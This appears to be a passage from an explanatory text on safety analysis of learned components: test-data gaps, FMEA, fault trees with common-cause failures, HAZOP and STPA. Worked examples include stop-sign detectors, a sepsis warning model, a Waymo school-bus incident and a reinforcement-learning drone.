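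Not every model fails at a new hospital. After training on CheXpert, ResNet101, another of the designs, scored 0.816 on CheXpert and 0.880 on PadChest, so it did better on the unfamiliar patients. After training on the Boston images, it scored 0.860 on PadChest, while DenseNet161 scored only 0.490. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the choice of collections matters more than the choice of design, but such a large difference between designs is hard to reconcile with that. They used only one random seed, so some of the variation may be chance. Because the Boston and Stanford collections used the same labelling software, a drop to chance level between them suggests that differences in image processing contributed, as well as differences between patients.

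A held-out test can reveal some weaknesses if developers break down the score by subgroup. In PadChest, patients under 40 made up 6 percent of the data, and DenseNet161 scored 0.682 on them, compared with 0.966 for patients aged 40 to 64. The number of examples does not fully explain such differences, since the model scored only 0.824 on patients over 65, who were the largest group at 63 percent.

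### What the gap does to each analysis

In requirements engineering, the claim that the test data resemble the conditions of use is an environment assumption, and the usual test cannot show that it is false. Suppose the specification allows the detector to miss up to 2 percent of signs. The detector misses 1.4 percent of the signs in the test data, so the engineers record the requirement as met. On the road it misses 6.7 percent, but anyone who checks the test report will find a passing score.

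In hazard analysis, the gap leads to wrong failure rates. For a vehicle that passes 20 stop signs a day, the test score predicts one miss about every four days, but the true rate is more than one a day. The error becomes much larger when engineers rely on redundancy. Suppose the vehicle has two detectors, each with the error rates given above, and their misses are independent at any given time of day. Squaring the test score suggests that both miss the same sign 0.019 percent of the time. The correct figure on the road is

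0.70 × 0.01² + 0.30 × 0.20² = 1.2%

This is more than 60 times as high. Darkness makes both detectors worse at once, so they tend to fail together even though neither affects the other. Part of the discrepancy would remain even if the test set had the right mix, because squaring the true average of 6.7 percent gives 0.45 percent, which is still far too low.

Hazard analysis also has to consider what a controller does when its model of its surroundings is wrong. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, that involved Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system in conditions such as glare. Tesla had software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately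 before the crash. Tesla estimated that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine.

NHTSA has not established that gaps in the training data caused these failures, and a camera blinded by the sun gives any model little information. The case is still relevant to failure rates, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so even records from the road can be unrepresentative. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

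In threat modelling, the average is of little use because the attacker chooses the conditions. An attacker who wants the vehicle to miss a sign can wait until dark, which raises the chance of a miss from 1 to 20 percent. Stickers on the sign can create a condition that the training images never included, and an attacker with access to the training data might be able to plant a weakness there. The National Academies cite RobustBench, a benchmark of images altered to mislead a model, on which the best accuracy was not much above 70 percent.

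All this makes the analyses harder, because a reviewer can learn so little from the weights that engineers have to guess in advance which conditions affect the model. Some of these conditions would never affect a person's judgement, such as the text in the corner of an X-ray. It also makes the analyses more important, because developers can deliberately collect images of a condition only if somebody has thought of it.

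### Do larger and more varied data solve the problem?

Many developers would try to fix this by collecting more data from more places. If that made the error the same in every condition, the shares in the formula would no longer matter, and a test on any mix of conditions would give the right answer. Training data need not match the conditions of use exactly, as long as they are varied enough to bring the errors close together.

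Robotics provides some of the best evidence for this view. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that controls household robots. Its developers trained versions of it on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same so that only their variety changed. They then tested the robots on tasks such as putting dishes in a sink, in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 performed about as well as a comparison model trained on the test rooms themselves.

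That is an impressive result, since the comparison model had the advantage of representative data. But the approach also needed data from other robots and from the web, and performed much worse without it. The robots improved more slowly with unfamiliar types of object than with new examples of familiar types. Matching the comparison model also does not guarantee a low error rate, and errors matter more for a car at a junction than for a robot at a sink.

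Evidence from weather forecasting is mixed on whether learned models fail on events that are rare in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with a leading physics-based system on tropical cyclones, which are rare in the training data. The best learned model, FGN, forecast a storm's position better than the physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms compared from 2025. However, FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based system came closer to the reference values.

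The experiment by Sun and colleagues helps explain the difference. A storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are common in the data, and their model trained without strong storms predicted paths about as well as the one trained with them. Strong winds near the centre are rare, and the historical data on which these models first train also understate cyclone winds. Adding more data with the same flaw would not remove this bias, and Chalumeau and colleagues found signs that it persisted after further training on other data.

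In pathology, training on more data has helped but has not solved the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness to differences between medical centres. None of the models was fully robust, and correcting for stains and other differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) described further training of ten models to reduce the effect.

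A huge collection may also be less varied than its size suggests. In 2011 Torralba and Efros introduced "Name That Dataset", a test in which a model must identify which collection an image comes from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the test with much larger and more diverse collections, and modern networks could still tell them apart with high accuracy. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that networks could almost always identify the collection even from object outlines or boxes alone. These differences might be harmless for a given task, but a developer who trains a stop-sign detector on such a collection can find out only by measuring the detector's error separately in each condition the vehicle will meet.

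## Finding hazards component by component: failure modes, fault trees and guide words

Engineers have three long-established methods for working out how each component could go wrong and what would follow: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They differ mainly in where they start.

| Method | Starting point | What the engineers do | Result |
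|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of components | Trace each way a component can go wrong forwards to its effects | A ranked table of failure modes and safeguards |
| Fault tree analysis | One outcome to avoid | Trace it backwards to its causes | The combinations of causes that can produce it, and its probability |
| HAZOP | A diagram of how the system should work | Apply guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each part | A list of deviations with causes, consequences and remedies |

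### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military developed FMEA in 1949 and Ford later adapted it for cars, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), which applies the method to vehicle cameras, divides it into four stages. Engineers list the failure modes, establish the causes and effects of each, rank them by risk, and act on the worst.

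NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) shows why it helps to separate failure modes, using the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure brought down the system, the risk would be about 2 in 1,000. But 90 percent of failures only stop that amplifier's output, and the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5 percent are short circuits, which bring down the system, and the engineers cautiously assume that the remaining 5 percent do too. The risk from single failures is therefore about 2 in 10,000.

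Engineers usually rank failure modes by scoring each one for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability, then multiplying the scores. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes an occurrence scale from below 0.01 percent of cases to above 5 percent. Its detectability scale measures the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5.

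In his lecture slides, *Risk and Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner calls "wrong prediction" a very coarse failure mode for a learned component. It can be divided according to the form of the output. The stop-sign detector produces boxes with positions and names, so it can omit a box, add one, misplace one or misname one. In the illustrative table below, severity runs from 1 (no harm) to 10 (death), and lack of detectability runs from 1 (the vehicle almost certainly notices in time) to 10 (nothing would notice). The detectability ratings assume that the vehicle carries a map of signs.

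| Failure mode | Effect | Severity in a mild case | Severity in a bad case | Lack of detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sign | The vehicle does not stop | 1: the junction is empty | 10: a cyclist is crossing | 8: only the map can reveal it |
| False sign | The vehicle stops for no reason | 1: the road is empty | 8: a lorry follows closely | 5: the map shows no junction |
| Right sign, wrong place | The vehicle stops too early or too late | 1: it stops a metre short of the line | 10: it stops in a cyclist's path | 6: the estimated position jumps between frames |
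| Wrong class, such as "give way" | The vehicle slows but may not stop | 1: it has a clear view of an empty road | 10: a hedge hides a cyclist | 4: the sign's shape and the map both disagree |

A missed sign is the hardest to detect because the detector produces no box that other software could check.

The two severity columns differ so much because severity depends on what else is happening. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain that when a detector misses a pedestrian, the risk may be negligible if the person is on the pavement but catastrophic if the person is in the vehicle's path. Distance also matters, since missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while missing a distant one may be harmless (*The missing link*, 2021).

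Averaging the two columns would be misleading, because the scores only put outcomes in order, and a death is not ten times as bad as a wasted stop. If 95 percent of junctions are empty, the average severity of a missed sign is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. If a lorry follows closely 30 percent of the time, a false sign averages 3.1 and looks worse. If only the bad case is used, every failure mode scores 8 or more and the ranking is of little use to the engineers. It is better to give each context its own row. According to the 2018 study of the protective vehicle, it is difficult to find a complete or at least representative set of scenes for a driverless vehicle. The operational design domain is a sensible place to start.

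The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a version of FMEA by Salay and colleagues that is specific to classification. NASA warns that FMEA is futile if it becomes form-filling. NASA also notes that FMEA covers single failures and not combinations, so the amplifier table omits the case in which both amplifiers fall silent.

### Fault trees

A fault tree shows how events can combine to cause an unwanted outcome, called the top event. Engineers write down the top event and then its immediate causes. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one is enough and an AND gate if all must occur. They repeat this for each cause until they reach basic events, which they do not break down further. Kästner suggests using a violated system requirement as the top event and looking among its causes for violated specifications and environment assumptions.

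Suppose the stop-sign vehicle also has a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a second learned detector that finds signs in the lidar data. With invented probabilities for each sign, a small tree looks like this:

- The vehicle enters the junction without stopping (OR)
  - Neither detector reports the sign (AND)
    - The camera detector misses it: 1 in 100
    - The lidar detector misses it: 1 in 100
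  - The object database discards the sign: 1 in 100,000
  - The brakes do not respond: 1 in 1,000,000

If the basic events are independent, engineers multiply probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate they can add them, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000111, or about 1 in 9,000

The tree also yields the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Here the database and the brakes each form a cut set alone, so neither has a backup. NASA adds a "No Miracles" rule, under which engineers must not assume that an unexpected failure, such as the engine stalling just before the junction, will interrupt the sequence. It also advises against combining FMEA tables into a tree, because the tables may omit causes and don't show how the causes overlap.

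The multiplication at the AND gate is the riskiest step. Suppose a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as fog that was absent from both training sets. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its handbook on assessing risk at power plants, describes a simple way to model it. The beta-factor model splits a component's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both detectors miss the sign with a probability of

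βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 900

instead of 1 in 10,000. A vehicle that passes 20 signs a day would have a double miss about every 46 days, not every 500. A third detector with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared part alone comes to 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared part to a twentieth of the misses would bring the figure down to about 1 in 1,700.

The effect of common-cause failures grows with the amount of redundancy. In NASA's example, three components that each fail once in 1,000 uses would all fail together once in a billion uses if their failures were independent. If just 1 percent of failures have a common cause, all three fail together once in 100,000 uses.

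### Why learned components fail together

The NRC handbook lists four things that can make redundant components fail together: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Components that look different may still share a part, as at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, where the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.

Shared training data can make learned components fail together, just as a shared design can. Developers often record camera and lidar data during the same drives, so if none of those drives were foggy, neither detector is trained on fog. They may also use the same labels for both detectors, so both learn the annotators' mistakes.

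Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always err on the same images. It was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks trained on the same data. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference, but training on separate data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66.

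If two networks have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is approximately ρp + p². Two detectors that each miss 1 percent of signs, with correlations in the measured range, would both miss about 1 sign in 135 to 1 in 175. This is a rough guide at best, because the correlations were measured on networks that were wrong on roughly 10 to 35 percent of images, and they may differ at lower error rates.

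Training on separate data also made each network less accurate. A calculation from the reported averages suggests that the share of letters both networks got wrong stayed at about 6.5 percent, while the share of photographs both got wrong rose from about 22 to 26 percent. So separate training data do not guarantee a safer pair, even when they make the networks' errors less alike.

Combining different sensors probably helps more than combining networks that share one. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same driving scenes and recorded which objects each one found. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 percent of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6 percent. Both missed the same 5.2 percent of objects, compared with the 2.9 percent expected if their errors were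 independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, far below the figures for networks that share a sensor, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Some objects are hard for any sensor to detect, so shared training data need not explain all of the excess overlap. The study did not examine weather or lighting.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to faults that corrupt or delay sensor data before the system combines it. These faults are another shared cause of failure, and a fault tree that lists only the sensors and their detectors would miss them.

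Gottschalk and colleagues show that engineers save little testing by proving that the correlation is low and then relying on the multiplication. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pair of detectors misses fewer than 1 sign in 10,000, engineers could test it on about 30,000 signs and find no double miss. Showing that the correlation is at most 0.01 takes roughly as many signs and would still allow a double-miss rate of about 1 in 5,000.

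### What the numbers are worth

Estimates of occurrence are the weakest part of these analyses when a component is learned. Valves have known failure rates because they wear out and operators keep records of them. A detector does not wear out, and it normally gives the same answer for the same image, so how often it misses foggy signs depends on how often the vehicle meets fog. Its developers may not have measured either rate. One can also object that a model's error is not a failure, since the model has computed exactly what its weights determine. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that some inputs or gaps in the data trigger errors that recur with certainty, so developers must eliminate these errors rather than rely on a probability.

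Multiplying the scores can also give a rare fatal failure the same rank as a frequent nuisance. A failure mode with severity 10 and occurrence 2 gets the same product as one with severity 2 and occurrence 10, if they are equally detectable.

These objections are a good reason not to present 1 in 900 as the vehicle's measured risk, but they matter much less for deciding what to fix first. In the example with two detectors, the shared cause accounts for most double misses if it causes more than about 1 miss in 100. Engineers who cannot tell whether the true share is 5 percent or 50 percent should still deal with the fog before they add a third detector. NASA recommends this kind of check, varying an uncertain probability to see how much the result changes.

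Some FMEA findings don't depend on failure rates. If the vehicle had no map, the FMEA would show that nothing could reveal a missed sign. Engineers could then add a safeguard without settling the argument about how often signs are missed.

### Hazard and operability studies

The objection that nothing has failed applies less to HAZOP, which came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains that HAZOP considers deviations from what the designers intended rather than failure modes. A deviation can occur even when every part works.

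*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis in four steps. A team of specialists agrees on the scope, then divides the system into elements called nodes. For each node, the team combines guide words such as "no", "less", "part of" and "early" with attributes such as flow or temperature to identify possible deviations. Finally, it looks for the causes and consequences of each plausible deviation and proposes remedies.

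Guide words can be applied to the message that the stop-sign detector sends to the object database. "No" and "other than" produce the missed sign and the wrong class, which are already in the FMEA table, but other guide words reveal problems that the table left out. "More" suggests two boxes for one sign, which use up room in the database. "Less" suggests a box around only half of a partly hidden sign. If the software judges distance by width, it will place the sign twice as far away as it is. "Late" suggests a correct but delayed report. At 30 mph, a vehicle that slows at 3 metres per second squared needs 30 metres to stop, and a half-second delay adds almost 7 more.

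The results depend heavily on the team. According to the 2016 study, there is no systematic method for adapting the guide words to a new field, and the number of combinations can grow very large. Ten nodes with three attributes each and eight guide words produce 240 deviations to discuss.

Qi and colleagues adapted the method to learned components and tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. They applied guide words at three levels: the whole system, the model's development process, and the model's internal structure. They added the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (altered by an attacker) and "incapable" (impossible to label). At the system level, "no" data from the camera could make the vehicle drift into an unsafe area, and one remedy was a second guidance system that uses sound. At the development level, applying "wrong" to labels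 led them to checks on the annotators' work.

The internal level was less productive, at least in the published examples. The remedies it produced include using more layers and choosing a suitable learning rate, which is ordinary advice on training a network. Qi and colleagues say a team can stop before this level if it has already found and dealt with all the hazards. They did not test whether their version finds more real problems than ordinary HAZOP.

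There is better evidence for a HAZOP of computer vision in general. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine vision experts spent a year on it and produced more than 900 entries. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel and colleagues, 2015) tested the list by marking where its hazards appeared in two popular collections of test images for stereo vision, which judges depth by comparing the views of two cameras. All six stereo programs tested did worse at those places than on average. A follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), used five collections and nine programs, and images with listed hazards again tended to be the difficult ones. It also listed hazards that none of the collections covered.

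The conditions that the experts found using guide words do cause errors, and a developer can use a list of such conditions to decide which images to collect. The tests covered only hazards on the list, so they did not measure how many the experts had overlooked.

A related method called SHARD uses just five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applied SHARD to a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays, and combined it with an analysis of how people and the robot control each other. Many of the hazards identified came from actions at the wrong time, or from a person or the robot misreading the situation, rather than from component failures.

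## Finding hazards in the control loop: system-theoretic process analysis (STPA)

Stefanakos and colleagues used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to study how people and the mammography robot control each other. STPA rests on the theory of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can the interaction of parts that all work as designed.

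*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines that its software had to shut down at touchdown. Sensors on the legs reported touchdown but also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, yet nobody wrote them into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. But the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

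Thomas (2024) traces the crash through the control loop. The sensors sent a touchdown signal in mid-air, so the software recorded the spacecraft's state as "on the ground". The software then applied the rule for shutting down the engines as written, but to a false record.

Accidents can also come from a missing signal. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in real aircraft. The nose of a real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The better remedy was to change the software, though an engineer who looked only at the pedals would have ordered stronger ones.

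Methods that examine parts separately can identify such causes, although Leveson and Thomas argue that they cannot. A HAZOP team could have applied the guide word "early" to the start of the lander's software, and a fault tree can include a false assumption among its causes. STPA directs attention differently, though, because analysts must ask what information the sender of each command needs in order to issue it safely.

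### The steps of the analysis

Stakeholders first choose the losses they want to prevent. The analysts then list hazards, each of which should describe a state of the whole system, such as "the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". "Brake failure" is a cause rather than a hazard, and analysts who start from one cause easily overlook others. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the aircraft must keep a minimum distance from other objects". Analysts can add a second constraint in case the first is violated, for example that somebody must detect the violation and prevent a collision.

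Next, the analysts draw the control structure, placing each controller above whatever it controls. A controller may be a person, an organisation or software. Downward arrows are control actions, such as commands, and upward arrows are feedback. Each controller has a process model, its picture of the current situation, and a control algorithm, how it chooses actions based on that picture. For a pilot, these are a mental model and the procedures learned in training. A downward arrow shows that a controller can send a command, but the command may not be obeyed.

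The analysts then consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous, or in the wrong amount or direction.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long, if it is an action with a duration.

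Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", but analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each one applies. Automatic braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off, so every unsafe control action has to state its context. That context must be the true state of the world. "The computer brakes during take-off" is an unsafe control action, while "the computer's record shows that the aircraft has landed" is a possible explanation for it.

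Such explanations are called loss scenarios. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad command from a higher-level controller or act on wrong information about the situation. A correct command may also fail to reach the brakes. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft's anti-skid system makes the wheel-speed reading drop to zero for a moment, and the brake computer stops braking because it registers the aircraft as stopped. In another, aquaplaning and a crosswind keep the computer from registering a landing. The handbook also describes the Warsaw accident, which happened in these conditions, so this scenario is not evidence that STPA would have predicted them.

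### A wrong answer to a driverless car

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. There was no crash. A month earlier, Waymo had notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after reports of similar incidents.

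The NTSB was still investigating when it published this account in March, and it did not mention any broken part. Analysts using STPA would record the unsafe control action as "the remote assistant answers 'No' while the bus's signals are active", then look for explanations. The video might have been late or unclear, or the assistant might have been misled by the four human drivers who had just passed the bus. Better video would help only with the first explanation.

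The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice, but the car acted on the assistant's answer, so the answer worked as a command. A requirement could keep the car stationary while its own detector still reports the stop arms, whatever the assistant answers, but a false detection could then leave the car blocking the road.

### The sepsis warning system

The same question of whether a message is advice or a command arises in hospitals. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a warning system for late-onset sepsis in pre-term infants. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and the late-onset form appears after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble other conditions, and blood cultures often detect it only once it is well advanced. Physicians therefore tend to give antibiotics on suspicion, despite their harmful side effects.

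A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a linear model, which adds up weighted measurements, to estimate an infant's risk of sepsis before a physician suspects it. When Rismani and colleagues studied the model, it was running in shadow mode, so it produced results but physicians did not use them. The analysis of its clinical use therefore describes a planned system.

The main loss is an infant's death or injury, either from late treatment or from unnecessary antibiotics. The other losses are wasted time, damage to reputations, loss of privacy and poorer quality of care. Rismani and colleagues list three hazards for clinical use: the physician misunderstands the model's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late. By the handbook's rules, a physician's misunderstanding is a cause, not a hazard. "An infant with sepsis goes untreated" would be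 a better way to state the hazard, because it also covers cases where a blood sample is lost or a nurse doesn't pass on a message.

Rismani and colleagues drew two control diagrams. In the first, physicians are free to ignore the alarm, so they stand at the top and the alarm is feedback to them. In the second, the hospital requires them to act on the alarm, so the warning system stands above them and the alarm is a control action. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing feedback with control usually makes little difference to the results, since a later step considers missing or wrong feedback anyway. That may be true of the list of scenarios, but the remedies differ. A physician who is free to ignore a false alarm is a safeguard against it. If the hospital removes that freedom, it needs another safeguard, such as a second physician who can overrule the system.

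Rismani and colleagues identified 12 unsafe control actions in clinical use. The table below adapts them, with some of the details added for illustration.

| Control action | Not given | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system alerts the physician | No alarm as an infant develops sepsis | Alarm for a healthy infant | Alarm comes after the physician has noticed symptoms | Alarm stops before anyone has responded |
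| The physician orders a blood culture | No test for an infant with sepsis | Needless test | Test comes too early to show anything, or too late to help | Does not apply |
| The physician prescribes antibiotics | No treatment for an infant with sepsis | Treatment for a healthy infant | Treatment starts late | Treatment ends too soon, or continues after sepsis has been ruled out |

The study's published summary does not include the length of treatment, which matters because antibiotics can harm infants. Checking every action against all four categories is a simple way to catch such omissions.

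Rismani and colleagues go on to describe loss scenarios, but their guideline leaves out requirements. The next table adds requirements for a set of loss scenarios. The first scenario is invented, and the others are based on theirs.

| Loss scenario | Where the loop fails | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor comes loose, and the software replaces the missing reading with a normal one | Feedback to the model | The screen shows "no result" when a reading is missing |
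| A physician takes the absence of an alarm to mean that the infant is well | The physician's process model | Physicians test any infant with symptoms, whatever the model's result |
| The model has learned to recognise physicians' suspicions | The model's control algorithm | Developers remove data that exist only because somebody suspected sepsis |
| Staff ignore alarms because most are false | The response to the alarm | The system stays below a set number of false alarms per ward per day |

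The third scenario is a shortcut like the chest drain in the X-ray collections. If physicians order a certain test mainly when they suspect sepsis, the mere presence of that test in the records predicts the diagnosis. On the ward, a model that relies on it will raise the alarm only after a physician already suspects sepsis, which is too late for an early warning.

For the fourth scenario, suppose a ward has 20 infants and the system assesses each of them once an hour, or 480 times a day across the ward. If 1 percent of these assessments cause a false alarm, the staff hear about five a day. If one infant develops sepsis every ten days, there are 48 false alarms for each real case. A requirement that the model classify 99 percent of healthy infants correctly would allow this, so the requirement in the table limits the number of alarms that staff hear.

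Requirements can also make safety depend less on people's timing. For example, the mammography robot's workflow allows an X-ray only after the system has verified the patient's posture and its own readiness, and the radiographer has approved it. Stefanakos and colleagues used their findings to add requirements with the same aim.

### What the three case studies changed

Rismani and colleagues also studied an insulin pump and an image generator. They combined what they learned into a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

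The insulin pump uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The learned component, called the agent, sets the dose and timing, and a glucose monitor reports the patient's blood sugar. The patient makes no decisions in this loop. STPA needed almost no changes to fit this system. All 17 unsafe control actions in the operating loop amounted to giving too much or too little insulin. Their possible causes ranged from a badly designed reward to a monitor that takes readings at the wrong rate.

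STPA needed more adaptation for the image generator. Artists use such generators for storyboards, the sketches that show a client what a video will look like. The losses include creativity, diversity and reputation, and people disagree about these far more than about whether a crash is bad. Developers also have little insight into what the model has learned, so a system boundary around the model alone would have been of little use. Rismani and colleagues instead drew boundaries around the preparation of the data, the combination of the model with content filters, and the artist's use of the images.

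The analysis included the developers in the control diagram. Many of the 22 unsafe control actions in data preparation concerned coordination between a team responsible for safety and ethics and a team building the product. In one scenario, the safety team has too many reviews and sends its filter requirements late. The product team goes ahead with outdated filters, and harmful images end up in the training data. An audit of the model might find the images but would not show why they were there.

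Analysts using PHASE therefore consider a wider range of losses, include the development process in the analysis, and allow for components that are controllers in one setting and controlled in another. They also add loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a model can do before anyone has adapted the safeguards.

It is debatable how much of this is new, since the STPA handbook already covers any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, organisations as controllers, and control algorithms that become inadequate over time. PHASE is still a useful reminder that a learned controller can change with every update, so an analysis of an earlier version may no longer apply.

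The case studies do not show whether PHASE finds more hazards than ordinary STPA, because no second team analysed the same systems with the older method. The lead author carried out the analyses, with advice from experts and co-authors, and another analyst might have drawn different diagrams. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to developers of the most advanced AI models and expect such differences between analysts. Loss scenarios are especially open-ended, since there is no obvious point at which to stop looking for causes. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing these scenarios that is meant to make gaps easier to find.

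### A controller with no readable rule

To find loss scenarios, analysts have to ask whether the control algorithm is flawed. For the sepsis model, they can look at the weights and see, for example, that a faster heartbeat raises the estimated risk. They can't do this for a neural network that flies a drone by turning sensor readings directly into movements. Nobody can identify the part of the network that represents "tree ahead" (the process model) or the rule for steering around it (the control algorithm). The analysts also have no list of commands to examine, because the network never issues a command called "avoid the tree".

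Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, offer a way around this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Training looks for the policy π, a rule that turns observations into actions, with the highest expected total reward:

π* = arg max E[Σ γᵗrₜ | π]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With the study's value of 0.99, a penalty for a crash 100 steps ahead counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The designers have to express everything they want, including safety, in this one sum. If the penalty for flying close to a tree is too small, the agent may learn to do so because it reaches its target sooner.

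RL-STPA keeps this training on the whole task but splits the mission into phases for the analysis. Engineers treat the agent's behaviour in each phase as a control action and apply the four categories to it. They then run the agent through each phase many times while varying the conditions, for instance by adding wind, delaying the sensor data or blocking part of the view. Rather than a faulty rule, they look for the conditions under which the behaviour becomes unsafe, which they can find without interpreting the network's internals.

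### The drone experiment

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. One of the hazards they define is the drone coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They split the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They trained the agent for 20 million steps. The published results cover the obstacle avoidance phase. In this phase, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach the other side.

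In the category for wrong duration, the drone's table of unsafe control actions lists an avoidance manoeuvre that is too weak, but the handbook treats a wrong amount as a wrongly given action. As a result, the table has no entry for a drone that starts to avoid the tree correctly but turns back towards its target too soon.

The drone made 20 runs in each condition. With a single tree, the results were:

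| Wind (metres per second) | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| 9 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| 18 | 8 of 20 | 40% |

In still air, a cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90 percent. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided that obstacles do not vary in size, a condition few forests meet.

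The results do not support this conclusion even for identical trees. The 95 percent success rate means one failure in 20 runs, and with so few runs the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 25 percent. Even if the true rate is 5 percent, a drone that has to pass 20 trees on a delivery would clear them all only about 36 percent of the time, assuming the failures are independent.

The study's measure of success also misses hazards. In still air, the drone got past the tree every time but still came closer than 0.25 metres, which the study defines as a hazard. The success rate treats only runs that ended badly as failures, while STPA is meant to catch dangerous states before they cause a loss. Senczyszyn and colleagues defined a penalty that grows as the drone gets closer to the tree, but they report only success rates, so readers cannot tell how far inside the 0.25-metre limit the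 drone came.

The experiment found that success falls steeply somewhere between wind speeds of 4.5 and 9 metres per second, which a test in calm air would have missed. But it does not explain the failures. The agent may never have learned to correct for wind, or the drone may lack the power to resist it, and more training would solve only the first problem. Flying the same simulated drone with a conventional, hand-written controller could help tell the two apart.

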